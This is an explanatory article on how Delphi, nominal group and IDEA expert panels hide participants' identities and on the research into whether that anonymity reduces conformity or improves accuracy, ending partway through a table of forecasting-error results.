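# Anonymity in Delphi Panels and Other Structured Expert Elicitation

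## What is hidden from whom in Delphi, nominal group and IDEA panels

Structured expert elicitation is a family of procedures for collecting judgments from several people and combining them into one answer. Governments, hospitals and companies use it when they need a number that data can't settle in time, such as how far a pest will spread or how many patients will respond to a new drug. A facilitator (the person or team running the exercise) puts the same questions to a panel, shows the panelists some information about one another's answers, and usually lets them answer again. The Delphi method, the nominal group technique and the IDEA protocol all work roughly this way, and all separate at least some of the answers from the names of the people who gave them.

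Panels hide names because people around a table may defer to the most senior person or to whoever talks most, and neither rank nor talkativeness is much of a guide to who is right. Hiding names could make a panel's estimate less conformist without making it more accurate, since a panel that stops deferring to its most senior member loses something if that member knew the answer. Whether anonymity helps is a pressing question for panels that estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, because nobody can check most of their answers against events. Researchers use the word "anonymous" for several different arrangements, so anyone weighing the evidence first has to know what a given panel hid and from whom.

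### One question, three procedures

In early 2016, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues used IDEA to ask 76 people a set of questions about the Great Barrier Reef (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 2018). One question was how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would count per tow on Rib Reef that year. In a tow, a boat pulls an observer over the reef for two minutes. A facilitator could put the same question to a Delphi panel or a nominal group.

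The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, developed Delphi in the early 1950s. Each panelist answers a questionnaire alone. Suppose seven panelists write 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 4 and 60 starfish per tow. The facilitator works out the median, 0.3, and the quartiles, 0.1 and 4, and returns these figures to everyone without names. This summary is called controlled feedback, and it may include rationales, which are the panelists' written reasons for their estimates. Everyone then answers again. The panelist who wrote 60 can change that estimate or keep it, and the other panelists will not know who changed an estimate and who kept one. After a set number of rounds, or once the answers stop changing, the facilitator takes the median of the last round as the panel's answer.

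Using the median matters here because the mean of those seven answers is 9.3, almost entirely due to the 60. Dalkey (1969) argues more generally in *The Delphi Method* that, whatever the spread of answers, the median is at least as close to the truth as half the panel is. If the true figure is above the median, every answer below the median is further off, and the reverse holds if it is below.

Delphi panels in medicine rate statements more often than they estimate quantities. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes the usual form, in which panelists rate each statement, often on a nine-point scale, and add comments. In the second round, each panelist receives a questionnaire showing their own earlier rating, the panel's median and a selection of the comments. Most studies stop after two rounds because panelists drop out when there are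 more.

In the nominal group technique, panelists meet in one room and hear who proposed each idea, but nobody at the table sees who voted for it. The management scholars Andre Delbecq, Andrew Van de Ven and David Gustafson introduced the technique in the late 1960s and early 1970s. According to *Ideometrics*, an overview of methods for ranking ideas, they wanted to keep outspoken people from dominating a meeting. They designed it more for ideas than for numbers, so the starfish question would probably become "What will drive starfish numbers on Rib Reef this year?" Panelists first write down their ideas in silence, for up to twenty minutes. The facilitator then goes round the table, recording one idea from each person in turn without debate, until nobody has anything new to offer. Next, the panel discusses the ideas to clarify them and merge duplicates. Finally, each panelist privately ranks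 a few favourites, commonly five, with five points for the most important, and the facilitator adds up the points. Dunham (1998), in *Nominal Group Technique*, a users' guide that draws on the inventors' 1975 book, also ends with a private vote. If the panel needs a number, panelists can write down private estimates at this last step instead.

IDEA stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for better judgments about biosecurity, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, set out the steps. Panelists first look into the question on their own. They may consult anyone they like except one another. For a quantity such as starfish per tow, each panelist gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a level of confidence between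 50% and 100% that the truth lies inside the range. (For the probability of a single event they give only the lowest, highest and best figures.)

One panelist's range may carry 60% confidence and another's 90%, so the analyst stretches or shrinks every range to a common level, typically 80% or 90%. With B for the best guess, L and U for the lowest and highest values, C for the panelist's confidence and S for the common level, the rule is:

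lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C

upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

A panelist who answers 0.3, with a range of 0.1 to 0.8 and 60% confidence, therefore appears on a chart of 80% ranges with a range of about 0.03 to 0.97. The chart shows every panelist's range under a code name. The panel discusses the chart, in a meeting or in writing, only to sort out different readings of the question and share evidence, and nobody presses panelists to agree. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these estimates, normally with equal weights.

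The guide's worked example uses the Rib Reef question. In the first round, every panelist but one put the density at 0.5 or below. The exception, code-named LouLou, answered so high that the panel's mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three panelists, including LouLou, revised their answers, and the mean fell to 0.32. The survey later found 0.14. In the email discussion of the same question, printed in Hemming and colleagues' reef study, one participant withdrew an answer of 60 as a mistake and entered 0.6 after looking at the data again. A panelist who moves toward the group may therefore be correcting a mistake rather than deferring to the majority, and an observer who sees only the numbers cannot tell which.

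### How to score an estimate

Researchers can score an estimate of a quantity by its distance from the truth. Many panels give probabilities instead, and the usual measure for those is the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions, so lower scores are better.

The Australian Institute of Marine Science treats 0.22 starfish per tow as the threshold for an incipient outbreak. Suppose a facilitator had asked for the probability that Rib Reef would reach it. The count was 0.14, so the outcome is 0. A panelist who said 30% scores 0.3² = 0.09, and one who said 80% scores 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Some forecasting tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so figures from different studies are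 comparable only if they use the same formula. Even a large gain in accuracy may not be enough for a decision-maker. The worked-example panel's estimate fell from 10.16 to 0.32, but that was still above the 0.22 threshold.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a panelist gives a 70% chance to each of ten events, the panelist is well calibrated on those ten if seven happen and overconfident if only four do. Ranges can be checked the same way. Hemming and colleagues standardised ranges to 80% in the reef study, so a perfectly calibrated participant's ranges would contain the true value for eight questions out of ten. A single answer can't be well or badly calibrated, so a researcher needs a fair number of questions with known outcomes. Because a panelist can do well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, the reef team also measured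 how narrow the ranges were.

Neither measure captures conformity. Researchers can easily observe convergence, a narrowing of the spread of answers between rounds. Dalkey saw it regularly in RAND's experiments but did not count it as a success in itself, since a panel can converge on a wrong answer.

### Four things that people call anonymity

Anonymity can mean that panelists don't know who the others are, or that no one can connect a person with a vote. Khodyakov (2023), in *Generating evidence using the Delphi method*, uses the first sense and holds that a Delphi panel loses its anonymity once the organisers add a face-to-face discussion. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, use the second, so they don't contradict Khodyakov when they describe as anonymous an electronic keypad vote by panelists who sit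 in one room, know each other and have argued aloud.

The most common arrangement is unattributed answers: panelists see one another's answers without names, even if they know who is on the panel. (In an identified group, members see who gave each answer or comment.) Delphi keeps answers unattributed throughout, while a nominal group does so only for the vote, although organisers can extend this to other stages. In *Development of a core outcome set for clinical trials*, a study of medicines for older people, the organisers gave each participant an identification code and showed the first written thoughts on screen without names. The participants then gave their views one by one and discussed them together, so their contributions were unattributed mainly during the writing and the vote.

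IDEA also has a gap in anonymity, between its two rounds of estimates. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) advises organisers of live workshops to introduce the experts to each other, then show the first-round plots without names so that seniority and reputation do not affect how people read them. The facilitator next asks why the estimates differ. A panelist who explains aloud why the figure should be high largely reveals which plot is theirs. If each person keeps the same code across all the questions, colleagues who identify one of a panelist's answers can find the rest. Written discussion reveals less. In the reef study, participants sent their comments to the facilitator, who compiled them and circulated them to each group every day. In either format the second estimate is private, so colleagues may know what a panelist argued but not what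 that panelist finally answered. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, an IDEA exercise on emerging issues, participants talked freely between rounds, but the organisers kept the scores anonymous in both rounds so that peer pressure would not affect them.

Some panels also hide their membership, so panelists do not know who else is taking part. This is possible with a questionnaire but not in a meeting, so IDEA panels, which begin with a joint call or workshop, usually do without it. On ExpertLens, RAND's online platform for Delphi-style panels, participants typically learn whether a comment came from a researcher, a policy maker or a clinician, but not the person's name. Khodyakov says that participants in mixed panels often prefer this, because it helps them put an answer in context. Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026), in *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, warn that deference to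 authority may survive in an anonymous panel if people can see institutional affiliations. A job title or an employer signals a person's status as well as what they are likely to know. Khodyakov writes from experience with the platform and Nasa and colleagues write a commentary, so neither establishes how much deference a role label alone produces. Some organisers of mixed panels avoid the problem by filtering the feedback. In the few Delphi studies with both patients and professionals that McMillan and colleagues mention, the patients received only other patients' first-round answers.

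It is rarer to hide from the facilitator who gave each answer. Doing so could matter a lot if the facilitator is well known in the field or works for the body funding the study. Logullo and colleagues cite a panel that voted by anonymous poll on a video call, using software that hid the voters' identities from everyone, including the organisers. They also cite the more usual Delphi arrangement, in which one administrator knows who answered and keeps this from the co-chairs and the panel. Most Delphi facilitators would find it hard to work without this information, since someone has to send each panelist a questionnaire containing that panelist's own earlier ratings. IDEA analysts check the first-round answers for numbers in the wrong box or unit and ask the panelist about them. A facilitator who wants to weight panelists by their record on seed questions (questions whose answers the facilitator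 knows or will soon know) also has to link each person's answers, at least under a code.

The public may see less than the facilitator did, or more than the panelists did. Hemming and colleagues suggest in their guide that organisers may need panelists' permission to publish their names and credentials, and they recommend printing the individual second-round estimates next to the average. A reader can then learn who sat on the panel and see all of these estimates without being able to tell who gave which one.

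| Protocol | Answers hidden from other panelists? | Membership hidden from other panelists? | Answers hidden from the facilitator? | Answers or names hidden from the public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Yes, in every round | Possible and common, but some panels show roles or affiliations | Usually not; personal feedback requires a link | Depends on the study; the main output is a group summary |
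| Nominal group technique | Ideas: no. Votes: yes | No; panelists meet | Possible, with unsigned sheets or an anonymous poll | Depends on the study |
| IDEA | Estimates: yes, in both rounds. Arguments: often not, in a live discussion | Usually not; panelists join an opening call or workshop | Usually not; the analyst checks individual answers | Individual estimates often appear without names; names appear with permission |

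A study that compares "anonymous Delphi" with "a meeting" may thus change several of these at once, and it also changes whether people talk. If the Delphi panel does better, that does not show that hiding names was the reason.

### What Dalkey thought each part of Delphi was for

Dalkey, who had worked on Delphi at RAND since 1953, did not credit anonymity with all of the method's benefits. His account begins with three faults of face-to-face discussion. The person who talks most has great influence on the group's opinion, though how much someone talks has very little to do with their knowledge. Much of the conversation, which he calls noise, serves individual or group interests and does nothing to solve the problem. Groups also press their members to conform.

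Dalkey then matches each fault with a feature of Delphi that reduces it. Anonymity reduces the effect of dominant individuals. Controlled feedback reduces noise because panelists receive a summary of the previous round instead of the conversation. The statistical group answer reduces the pressure to conform because the facilitator can compute a median from answers that still differ, so panelists don't have to agree. Dalkey thought this last feature had another, probably more important merit, which is that every panelist's opinion counts toward the result.

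Later writers have tended to combine these. Khodyakov says that answering privately and without a meeting reduces groupthink and the influence of dominant personalities, and Logullo and colleagues say that anonymity makes panelists less affected by the urge to conform. They may well be right, but on Dalkey's scheme a panel could hide every name and still push its members toward agreement, if the facilitator keeps running rounds until they agree. Many Delphi panels now do something close to this. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, found definitions of consensus that ranged from 51% to 80% agreement. They also warn that methods which seek consensus may reduce the variation between experts and so make the final uncertainty look smaller than it is. A panelist who learns that most of the panel rated a statement 8 knows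 the majority view even without names, and Nasa and colleagues say that in anonymous panels the direction of the majority can itself push people to shift.

IDEA keeps Dalkey's third feature, since the analyst averages the panelists' final answers, but gives up much of the second by letting them talk. The nominal group technique keeps a private vote and a sum of points, and deals with dominant people mainly by making everyone take turns. It also has a way of handling rank without concealing anything. McMillan and colleagues note that people with less power may not dare to contradict the more powerful in a nominal group, so organisers usually fill each meeting with people of similar status, for instance by holding separate sessions for pharmacists and their customers.

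### What authors should disclose

Published studies often don't report which of these arrangements they used. ACCORD, the guideline that Logullo and colleagues explain, is meant to fix this for health research. Under its item on anonymity, authors should state whether they planned anonymity, at which steps and for whom they applied it, and how they guaranteed it. They should also say so if they did not use it. Other items cover whether panelists answered alone or in a group, whether the feedback was anonymised, and whether the steering committee could vote. ACCORD covers only reporting, so researchers can still run their panels as they like.

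Its glossary defines anonymity as keeping participants' identities "unknown or disconnected to their votes", and says this may apply to the panelists, the researchers or both. The definition covers unattributed answers, hidden membership and answers that the facilitator cannot trace. It does not mention the public, though the paper advises care in anonymising any feedback that a study reprints.

In a warning attached to the item, Logullo and colleagues say that anonymity "may not always be desirable", because people cannot be held to account for votes that nobody can connect with them. Dalkey had counted much the same fact as an advantage. In his experience, anonymity and a group answer let panelists share the responsibility, which they found refreshing and which freed them from inhibitions. A panelist who will never have to defend an estimate can safely report an unpopular view, but can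 also get away with a careless one. Code names partly solve this problem if someone trustworthy holds the key. Other panelists cannot see who gave which answer, but the facilitator can, and can score each panelist once the outcomes are known.

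## Why hiding names might help or harm a group estimate

The usual argument for hiding names has three premises and a conclusion:

- Panelists move their answers toward those of high-status colleagues.
- Status is a poor guide to who is right.
- Panelists who cannot see names cannot defer to status.
- So a panel that hides names will give more accurate estimates.

People may defer less than this argument implies. *Improving the Delphi process* (Bolger and Wright, 2011), a review of what social psychology implies for Delphi, reports that people usually give too much weight to their own opinion and too little to advice. If panelists do the same, a panel may suffer more from members who ignore good evidence than from members who follow a famous colleague.

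Dalkey's remark about talkative people isn't enough to support the claim that status is a poor guide to accuracy, because talkativeness isn't the same as status and a professor may well know more than a student. Researchers have since compared status with accuracy directly in field tests of IDEA. Even if the link is weak, status can still be useful to a panelist who has nothing better to go on.

Hiding names may also fail to hide status. Specialists in a small field can often recognise a colleague's pet theory in an unsigned rationale. Bolger and Wright add that panelists may treat a confident answer as a mark of status, although confidence need not reflect expertise. Pinsonneault and Heppel (1997), in *Anonymity in Group Support Systems Research*, argue that anonymity is partly subjective and that its effect depends on how much group members care about being judged. On this view, secure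 software does little for a panel whose members suspect that someone can trace their answers.

Finally, hiding names may not improve the group's estimate even if it stops panelists from following a famous colleague. They may follow something else, such as the majority, and the majority may be further from the truth.

### Two reasons to follow other people

Dalkey cited the line experiments of the psychologist Solomon Asch when he wrote that groups press their members to conform. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, sat one student among a group of others who were secretly working for him. Everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth, and the student answered next to last. On 12 of the 18 trials, the others all gave the same, obviously wrong answer. The 123 students tested this way gave wrong answers on 36.8% of those trials, while 37 students who judged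 the same lines by themselves were wrong less than 1% of the time. About a quarter of the 123 never went along with the group, and about another quarter went along on eight or more of the 12 trials.

A student in Asch's experiment might go along with the group to avoid looking foolish, or because several people with good eyesight are unlikely to all be wrong. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave these motives the names that psychologists still use. Normative influence leads people to change an answer to gain approval or avoid disapproval. Informational influence leads them to change it because they take others' answers as evidence. Deutsch and Gerard illustrate informational influence with a person who judges two lines by eye and then learns that a reliable measuring instrument gives a different result. Most people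 would reconsider because the measurement is evidence, and no one's approval is at stake.

Hiding names should weaken normative influence, since nobody can disapprove of a panelist for an answer they cannot trace. It should leave most informational influence in place. If six out of seven colleagues give estimates near 5%, their agreement is evidence even if their answers are unsigned. But a panelist loses whatever they would have inferred from knowing who the six were.

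Deutsch and Gerard tested this with 101 students at New York University. Some sat with three of the experimenters' accomplices and answered aloud, as in Asch's study. Others sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. Lights on a panel appeared to show them the answers of three other students, but the experimenters controlled the lights. Each student faced 24 trials on which the others were wrong. Students who answered face to face made an average of 7.08 errors by following the others, and those behind partitions made 5.92. Anonymity removed about a sixth of the errors. Deutsch and Gerard attributed most of the remaining errors to informational influence, since people judging such lines alone make almost no mistakes.

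Asch found a much larger drop in errors when he let 14 students write their answers down while the rest of the group answered aloud. These students were wrong on 12.5% of the critical trials, about a third of the rate among students who spoke their answers. None of them followed the majority on the trials where it chose the most inaccurate line. The group was too small for the difference to be statistically conclusive. All but one of the students also assumed that Asch would later compare their answers with the majority's.

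The two experiments hid different things, which may explain part of the gap. Asch's writers kept their answers from the group, as panelists do in the final vote of a nominal group. Deutsch and Gerard's students believed that their answers lit up on everyone's display panel, which is closer to the unattributed feedback in Delphi. Many of them did not realise that the others could not tell whose answer was whose, so the experiment probably understates the effect of full anonymity.

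Neither result measures deference to rank, because the accomplices were fellow students and the pressure came from their unanimity. Judging lines is also easy, and a panelist forecasting something ten years away is much less sure than a student looking at a line. Deutsch and Gerard found that students made more errors when the experimenters took the lines away before anyone answered, and they expected less confident people to be more open to both kinds of influence.

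### Five panelists and one famous name

Suppose five panelists estimate what percentage of patients will stop taking a new drug within a year. Their first answers are 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30%, and the panelist who says 30% is famous. Everyone then revises by the same rule:

revised answer = (1 − w) × own answer + w × target

Panelists move toward a target answer, and w is the weight they put on that target. With w = 0.4, they close 40% of the distance to it. Models like this, in which people replace their estimates with weighted averages, are standard in research on group judgment.

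| First answer | Names shown: others move toward the famous panelist's 30% | Names hidden: all move toward the median, 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| 2% | 13.2% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 15% | 5% |
| 10% | 18% | 8% |
| 30% (famous) | 30% | 20% |
| Median | 15% | 5% |
| Range | 17.4 points | 17.4 points |

If the panelists see names and follow the most famous member, the median triples from 5% to 15%, but it stays at 5% if they see only the median. In both cases the range shrinks from 29 points to 17.4, because everyone closes the same share of the distance to a common target. So if an organiser reports only that opinions converged, readers can't tell whether the panel followed its most famous member.

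The example also doesn't show that the panel with hidden names did better. Its median is 5% and the named panel's is 15%, so the named panel is closer to the truth if more than 10% of patients stop taking the drug, and further away if fewer do. Hiding names matters more with more rounds. If the named panelists keep following their famous colleague, their median rises to 21% after another revision and to 24.6% after one more, while the panel with hidden names keeps following its own median and stays at 5%.

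The same dividing line applies if the five numbers are probabilities of a single event. If the event does not happen, an estimate of 15% has a Brier score of 0.0225 and one of 5% scores 0.0025. If it does happen, the scores are 0.7225 and 0.9025. One outcome is little evidence of which estimate was better, but over many such questions, panels that say 15% score better than panels that say 5% only if the events happen more than 10% of the time.

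The weight of 0.4 also doesn't show why people changed their estimates. It would be the same whether the four panelists wanted to please the famous colleague or thought that the colleague had read the trial data. A researcher could distinguish these reasons by asking for another estimate in private, since someone who changed only to please has no reason to keep the new answer when the colleague won't see it.

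### When a dominant panelist makes the group more accurate

Following a high-status panelist does not necessarily make a group's estimate worse on average, even if status is unrelated to accuracy. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) considers a group with one influential member who pulls the group's mean toward his or her own estimate. A moderate pull improves the mean if that member's estimate is on the same side of the mean as the truth, and worsens it otherwise. A strong pull from a very inaccurate member can carry the mean past the truth. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, any member is equally likely to be the influential one, so the chance that the influence helps is roughly the share of members whose first estimates are on the truth's side of the mean.

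In the drug example, the first mean is 9.6%, with three panelists below it and two above. Suppose the truth is 5%, and four panelists each move 40% of the way toward the estimate of a dominant fifth. If the dominant panelist said 1, 2 or 5%, the mean falls to between 6.2% and 7.8%, which is closer to the truth. If the dominant panelist is one of the other two, the mean moves further from the truth. A dominant panelist chosen at random therefore improves the estimate three times out of five. If the truth is 20%, this drops to two times out of five.

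Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, found a similar pattern when they reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Where the first estimates had a long tail of very high answers, groups with concentrated influence made smaller errors than groups with more equal influence. Where the estimates were closer to a normal bell curve, the reverse held. A few extreme answers can badly distort a simple average, and a dominant person, who is unlikely to have given one of them, pulls the average back. This is a problem for the argument for anonymity, but a smaller one for Delphi than for IDEA, because Almaatouq and colleagues measured the mean and Delphi panels usually report the median.

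A group can move toward its more accurate members without knowing who they are, which is a better reason to expect gains from hiding names than the mere absence of a dominant person. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) reports experiments in which participants exchanged only numbers and everyone had the same number of contacts. Exchanging estimates could make the group's average more accurate. Becker and colleagues attribute this to the more accurate participants making smaller revisions, so that the others moved toward them more than they moved toward the others. Bolger and Wright, drawing on the Delphi literature, likewise conclude that a panel improves when the people furthest from the truth change their answers the most. On this account, anonymity helps if it stops status from overriding that process, but it does not help a panel whose most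 stubborn members are wrong.

### What a panel loses when it hides names

Hiding names removes deference, but it also removes information that helps panelists judge one another's answers. If the panelist who said 30% ran the only earlier trial of the drug, the other four have good reason to move toward that answer, but without a name attached, it looks like an eccentric guess. Panelists in a specialised field often know things about one another that are more useful than rank, such as who collected the data or who has been wrong about this question before.

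Bolger and Wright propose that facilitators ask panelists for detailed rationales and share those with the panel in place of names, so that panelists can use good arguments to judge which estimates are closer to the truth. The panelist who ran the trial could write that 28% of patients dropped out of it, and others could find that number persuasive without knowing who supplied it. This works best when panelists can put their knowledge into words and others can check it. It works less well for intuition built over thirty years of practice, because readers then have to trust the writer, and the writer's record helps them decide whether to.

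Hiding names also lowers accountability, because a panelist's reputation no longer depends on how good their estimates are. How careless this makes people surely depends on the panel. People who volunteered because they care about the question may work hard anyway, but busy experts on the fourth round of a long questionnaire may not.

Being identifiable to the experimenter can make people conform less. In some versions of their experiment, Deutsch and Gerard asked students to write down a first answer before seeing anyone else's, sign the sheet, and hand it to the experimenter after each series. Errors fell from 5.92 to 1.38 in the anonymous condition and from 7.08 to 2.52 in the face-to-face condition. Both drops were far larger than the one anonymity produced. Students who wrote on a pad and erased each answer, so that nobody could see it, still made 3.90 errors in the anonymous condition.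 Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people's expectation that they will stand by their own judgment can counteract group pressure, and that this expectation is stronger when somebody else shares it. This favours the ordinary Delphi arrangement, in which the facilitator knows who gave each answer.

The students' first answers in the line experiments were almost always right, so sticking to them was sensible. In a forecasting panel many first answers are wrong, and sticking to them can make the group estimate worse. The early advocates of Delphi hoped that anonymity would free people from defending an opinion they had already voiced in public. An expert who has predicted 30% in a newspaper can move to 10% more easily when colleagues will not notice. Whether accountability improves a panel therefore depends on whether it makes people think harder before their first answer or only makes them stick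 to it afterwards.

### Anonymity and conformity to a shared norm

The social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE) implies that anonymity can increase social pressure, whereas the objections so far accept that anonymity reduces it. Stephen Reicher, Russell Spears and Tom Postmes set out the model in 1995 in reply to an older theory that people in an anonymous crowd lose their sense of self and ignore social norms. According to SIDE, people who cannot see one another's individual features pay more attention to what they have in common. If they already think of themselves as members of a group, they then follow its norms more closely.

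Postmes, Spears and colleagues (2001), in *Social Influence in Computer-Mediated Communication*, tested the idea on 21 groups of three or four students. Each student rearranged jumbled sentences, which contained many words about efficiency in some groups and about helping people in others. The groups then discussed by computer how an overcrowded hospital should cope. Every message carried a code such as A1 or B3, and in half the conditions the screen also showed a photograph of each member beside the code. Afterwards the students privately wrote down the solution they thought best, and raters scored on a five-point scale how far it favoured efficiency. In groups without photographs, the average was 3.70 after the efficiency sentences and 2.51 after the helping ones. In groups with photographs, the solutions did not shift towards the theme of the sentences and, if anything, leaned the other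 way.

In a second experiment, with 16 groups of four, only two members of each group saw the efficiency sentences. The other two began using the language of efficiency during the discussion, but only in groups without photographs. Members of the groups without photographs also identified more strongly with their group, and this stronger identification statistically accounted for much of the difference in solutions. In the first experiment, the difference in identification was too small to be reliable.

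Normative influence, as Deutsch and Gerard understood it, cannot easily explain this pattern, because anonymous people had less reason to fear their colleagues' disapproval. One of Deutsch and Gerard's own results fits SIDE rather well, though they attributed it to normative influence. They told some of the students behind partitions that they belonged to a team, and that the five most accurate of twenty teams would win theatre tickets. These students followed the others into an average of 12.47 errors, more than twice as many as anonymous students without a team, although every error hurt their team's chances. Seven of the fifteen spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the other members. They were still behind partitions, so anonymity evidently gave little protection against conformity once people felt they belonged to a group.

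In *Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online*, a review of research on the model, Spears and Postmes (2013) stress that the effect requires a shared identity. In an earlier experiment, psychology students in separate rooms moved toward the views they believed typical of psychology students when the researchers addressed them as psychology students, and away from those views when the researchers said they were interested in individual personalities. The wording of an invitation to a Delphi panel could move panelists in either direction. "As a toxicologist, how would you rate this risk?" calls on a shared identity more than "What is your own estimate?" does.

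Spears and Postmes also distinguish anonymity within a group from anonymity toward outsiders. A panelist who is anonymous to an employer or funder can express views that the employer or funder would punish, which may be an advantage even if anonymity within the panel strengthens its norms. A facilitator who wants candid views on a sponsor's favourite project may therefore need to hide names from the sponsor, but not necessarily from the other panelists.

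If SIDE applies to expert panels, it also weakens the case for sharing rationales instead of names. Spears and Postmes describe a study by Lee in which people communicating by computer focused more on the strengths and weaknesses of arguments when they could identify one another individually. When they could not, the prevailing group norm influenced them more than the quality of the argument. So an anonymous panel given detailed reasons may still settle on what its profession usually believes.

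Applying this to forecasts calls for caution. The hospital problem had no correct answer, so Postmes and colleagues could measure conformity but not accuracy. Their groups also exchanged messages freely for fifteen minutes, while a Delphi panelist may see only a median and two quartiles. IDEA's written discussions are closer to what those groups did. AURA Lab's *Social Identity Model of Deindividuation Effects*, an overview of the theory, reports a further criticism that the predictions depend so much on which identity people have in mind that they can look fitted to the results afterwards unless researchers measure that identity. A meta-analysis by Postmes and Spears favoured SIDE over the older theory of crowds, but that does not show that anonymity harms an expert panel.

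### What each account predicts

The accounts differ on what should happen when a facilitator hides names and changes nothing else. Some could be true at the same time. For example, anonymity might reduce deference to a senior panelist and also strengthen conformity to the profession's usual view.

| Account | Predicted effect on conformity | Predicted effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normative influence | Panelists move less toward high-status colleagues and toward a majority they privately doubt | Accuracy rises if those colleagues or that majority are wrong, and falls if they are right |
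| Informational influence | Panelists still move toward the median, because it remains evidence | Accuracy changes little through hiding names alone; it depends on how informative the feedback is |
| Unequal influence | No single panelist pulls the group as far | Accuracy rises if most first estimates lie on the wrong side of the mean, and may fall if most lie on the right side |
| Lost cues to expertise | Panelists move less toward the people who know most | Accuracy falls where panelists knew who the experts were and rationales do not make up for the names |
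| Lost accountability | No clear change | Accuracy falls if panelists put in less effort, and less so if the facilitator scores them individually |
| SIDE | Panelists move more toward the group's norm if they share a salient identity, and may move away from it if they think of themselves as individuals | Accuracy rises or falls with the accuracy of the norm |

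## Experiments comparing Delphi with meetings and nominal groups

Since the 1960s, researchers have compared Delphi with ordinary meetings by giving both the same kinds of question and checking which produces more accurate answers. Delphi panels have usually done at least as well as meetings, but the differences have been small and often statistically unreliable. Delphi has done better than nominal groups in some experiments and worse in others. Because Delphi panels differ from meetings in many ways besides anonymity, these results are more useful for choosing a format than for judging the effect of anonymity.

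### Delphi and discussion at RAND

In the spring and summer of 1968, Dalkey and five colleagues at RAND paid students to answer questions whose answers could be found in an almanac, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to make a reasoned guess. Two of the experiments compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion.

The first experiment used ten graduate students who were working at RAND for the summer. Dalkey split them into two groups of five and gave them 20 questions in four blocks. While one group discussed a block, the other answered it by questionnaire, and the groups swapped methods so that each answered ten questions each way. In the questionnaire sessions, the students sat in separate cubicles and made four rounds of estimates. From the second round on, they saw the median and quartiles of the previous round,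 and on some rounds they also gave reasons. In the discussions, they followed a script that had them pick a leader at random, list everything they knew that might be relevant, work out several ways to reach an answer, judge how solid each one was, and try to agree. They agreed on 19 of the 20 questions.

The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the face-to-face answer on 7. If the two formats were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. An analysis of variance found no significant difference, although a test based on ranks favoured the questionnaire. The meetings were unusually orderly, so Delphi might have a bigger advantage over an ordinary committee. The questionnaire answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse, so running four rounds doesn't seem to have helped.

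In the second experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions alone, saw the median and quartiles, and answered again. They then split into seven groups of three and one pair, discussed each question, and made a third individual estimate. Dalkey had warned them about the usual faults of discussion and asked them to guard against these.

| Change in the median of all 23 people | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
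|---|---|---|---|
| After feedback (round 1 to round 2) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After discussion (round 2 to round 3) | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Overall (round 1 to round 3) | 11 | 0 | 9 |

Feedback improved twice as many medians as it worsened, while discussion improved and worsened about the same number. But discussion always came after feedback, which may already have corrected the worst errors. Participants also gave their final estimates individually, so the experiment does not show what happens when people have to state or agree on an answer in front of colleagues.

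### From almanac questions to forecasts

Panels usually estimate things that nobody knows yet, which almanac questions only imitate. Dalkey describes a study by Campbell in which graduate students, some with business experience, forecast 16 economic indices a short time ahead. Some groups used Delphi for four rounds, while the others worked however they liked and could talk freely. The Delphi forecasts were more accurate on 13 indices and the others on 2. This is the most lopsided result in favour of Delphi in the early literature, but it is weaker than it looks because only two groups used Delphi and economic indices tend to move together, so a group that is right about one is likely to be right about several.

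Campbell then brought each group together to discuss four or five of the indices and agree on an answer. Discussion worsened three of four forecasts in one Delphi group and four of five in the other. In the other groups, it improved three of four and three of five. Dalkey took this as evidence that discussion harms estimates more often than it helps them, although it helped the non-Delphi groups more often than it harmed them. A simpler explanation is that the Delphi groups had less room to improve. In his own experiments, Dalkey found that when a group's first answer was very accurate, changing it was likely to make it worse.

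For *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, Brockhoff recruited 32 employees of local banks in Kiel, Germany, in 1973 and asked them about share prices, interest rates and foreign trade. Half the questions concerned facts about six months old, and half required forecasts, mostly up to six months ahead. Everyone first took part in a Delphi group of 5, 7, 9 or 11 people, who typed their answers at computer displays for five rounds. The computer returned the median, and people whose estimates lay outside the quartiles could add reasons, which the computer passed on anonymously. At a later session the same people, except for a few who were absent, met face to face and had to reach a unanimous answer without a chairperson.

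Brockhoff measured error as a share of the correct answer, so an error of 0.13 means an estimate was off by 13%. He compared the discussion groups' final answers with the Delphi groups' third round. Delphi had a lower average error on the fact questions (0.127 against 0.167) but a higher one on the forecasts (0.209 against 0.162). Brockhoff concluded that fact questions may not be suitable for testing which format forecasts best. This is a serious problem for the literature, because most of it relies on such questions.

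His tables also give the groups' errors before they exchanged any information. Averaged in the same way, these put the forecasts in a different light:

| Average error | Before feedback or discussion | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
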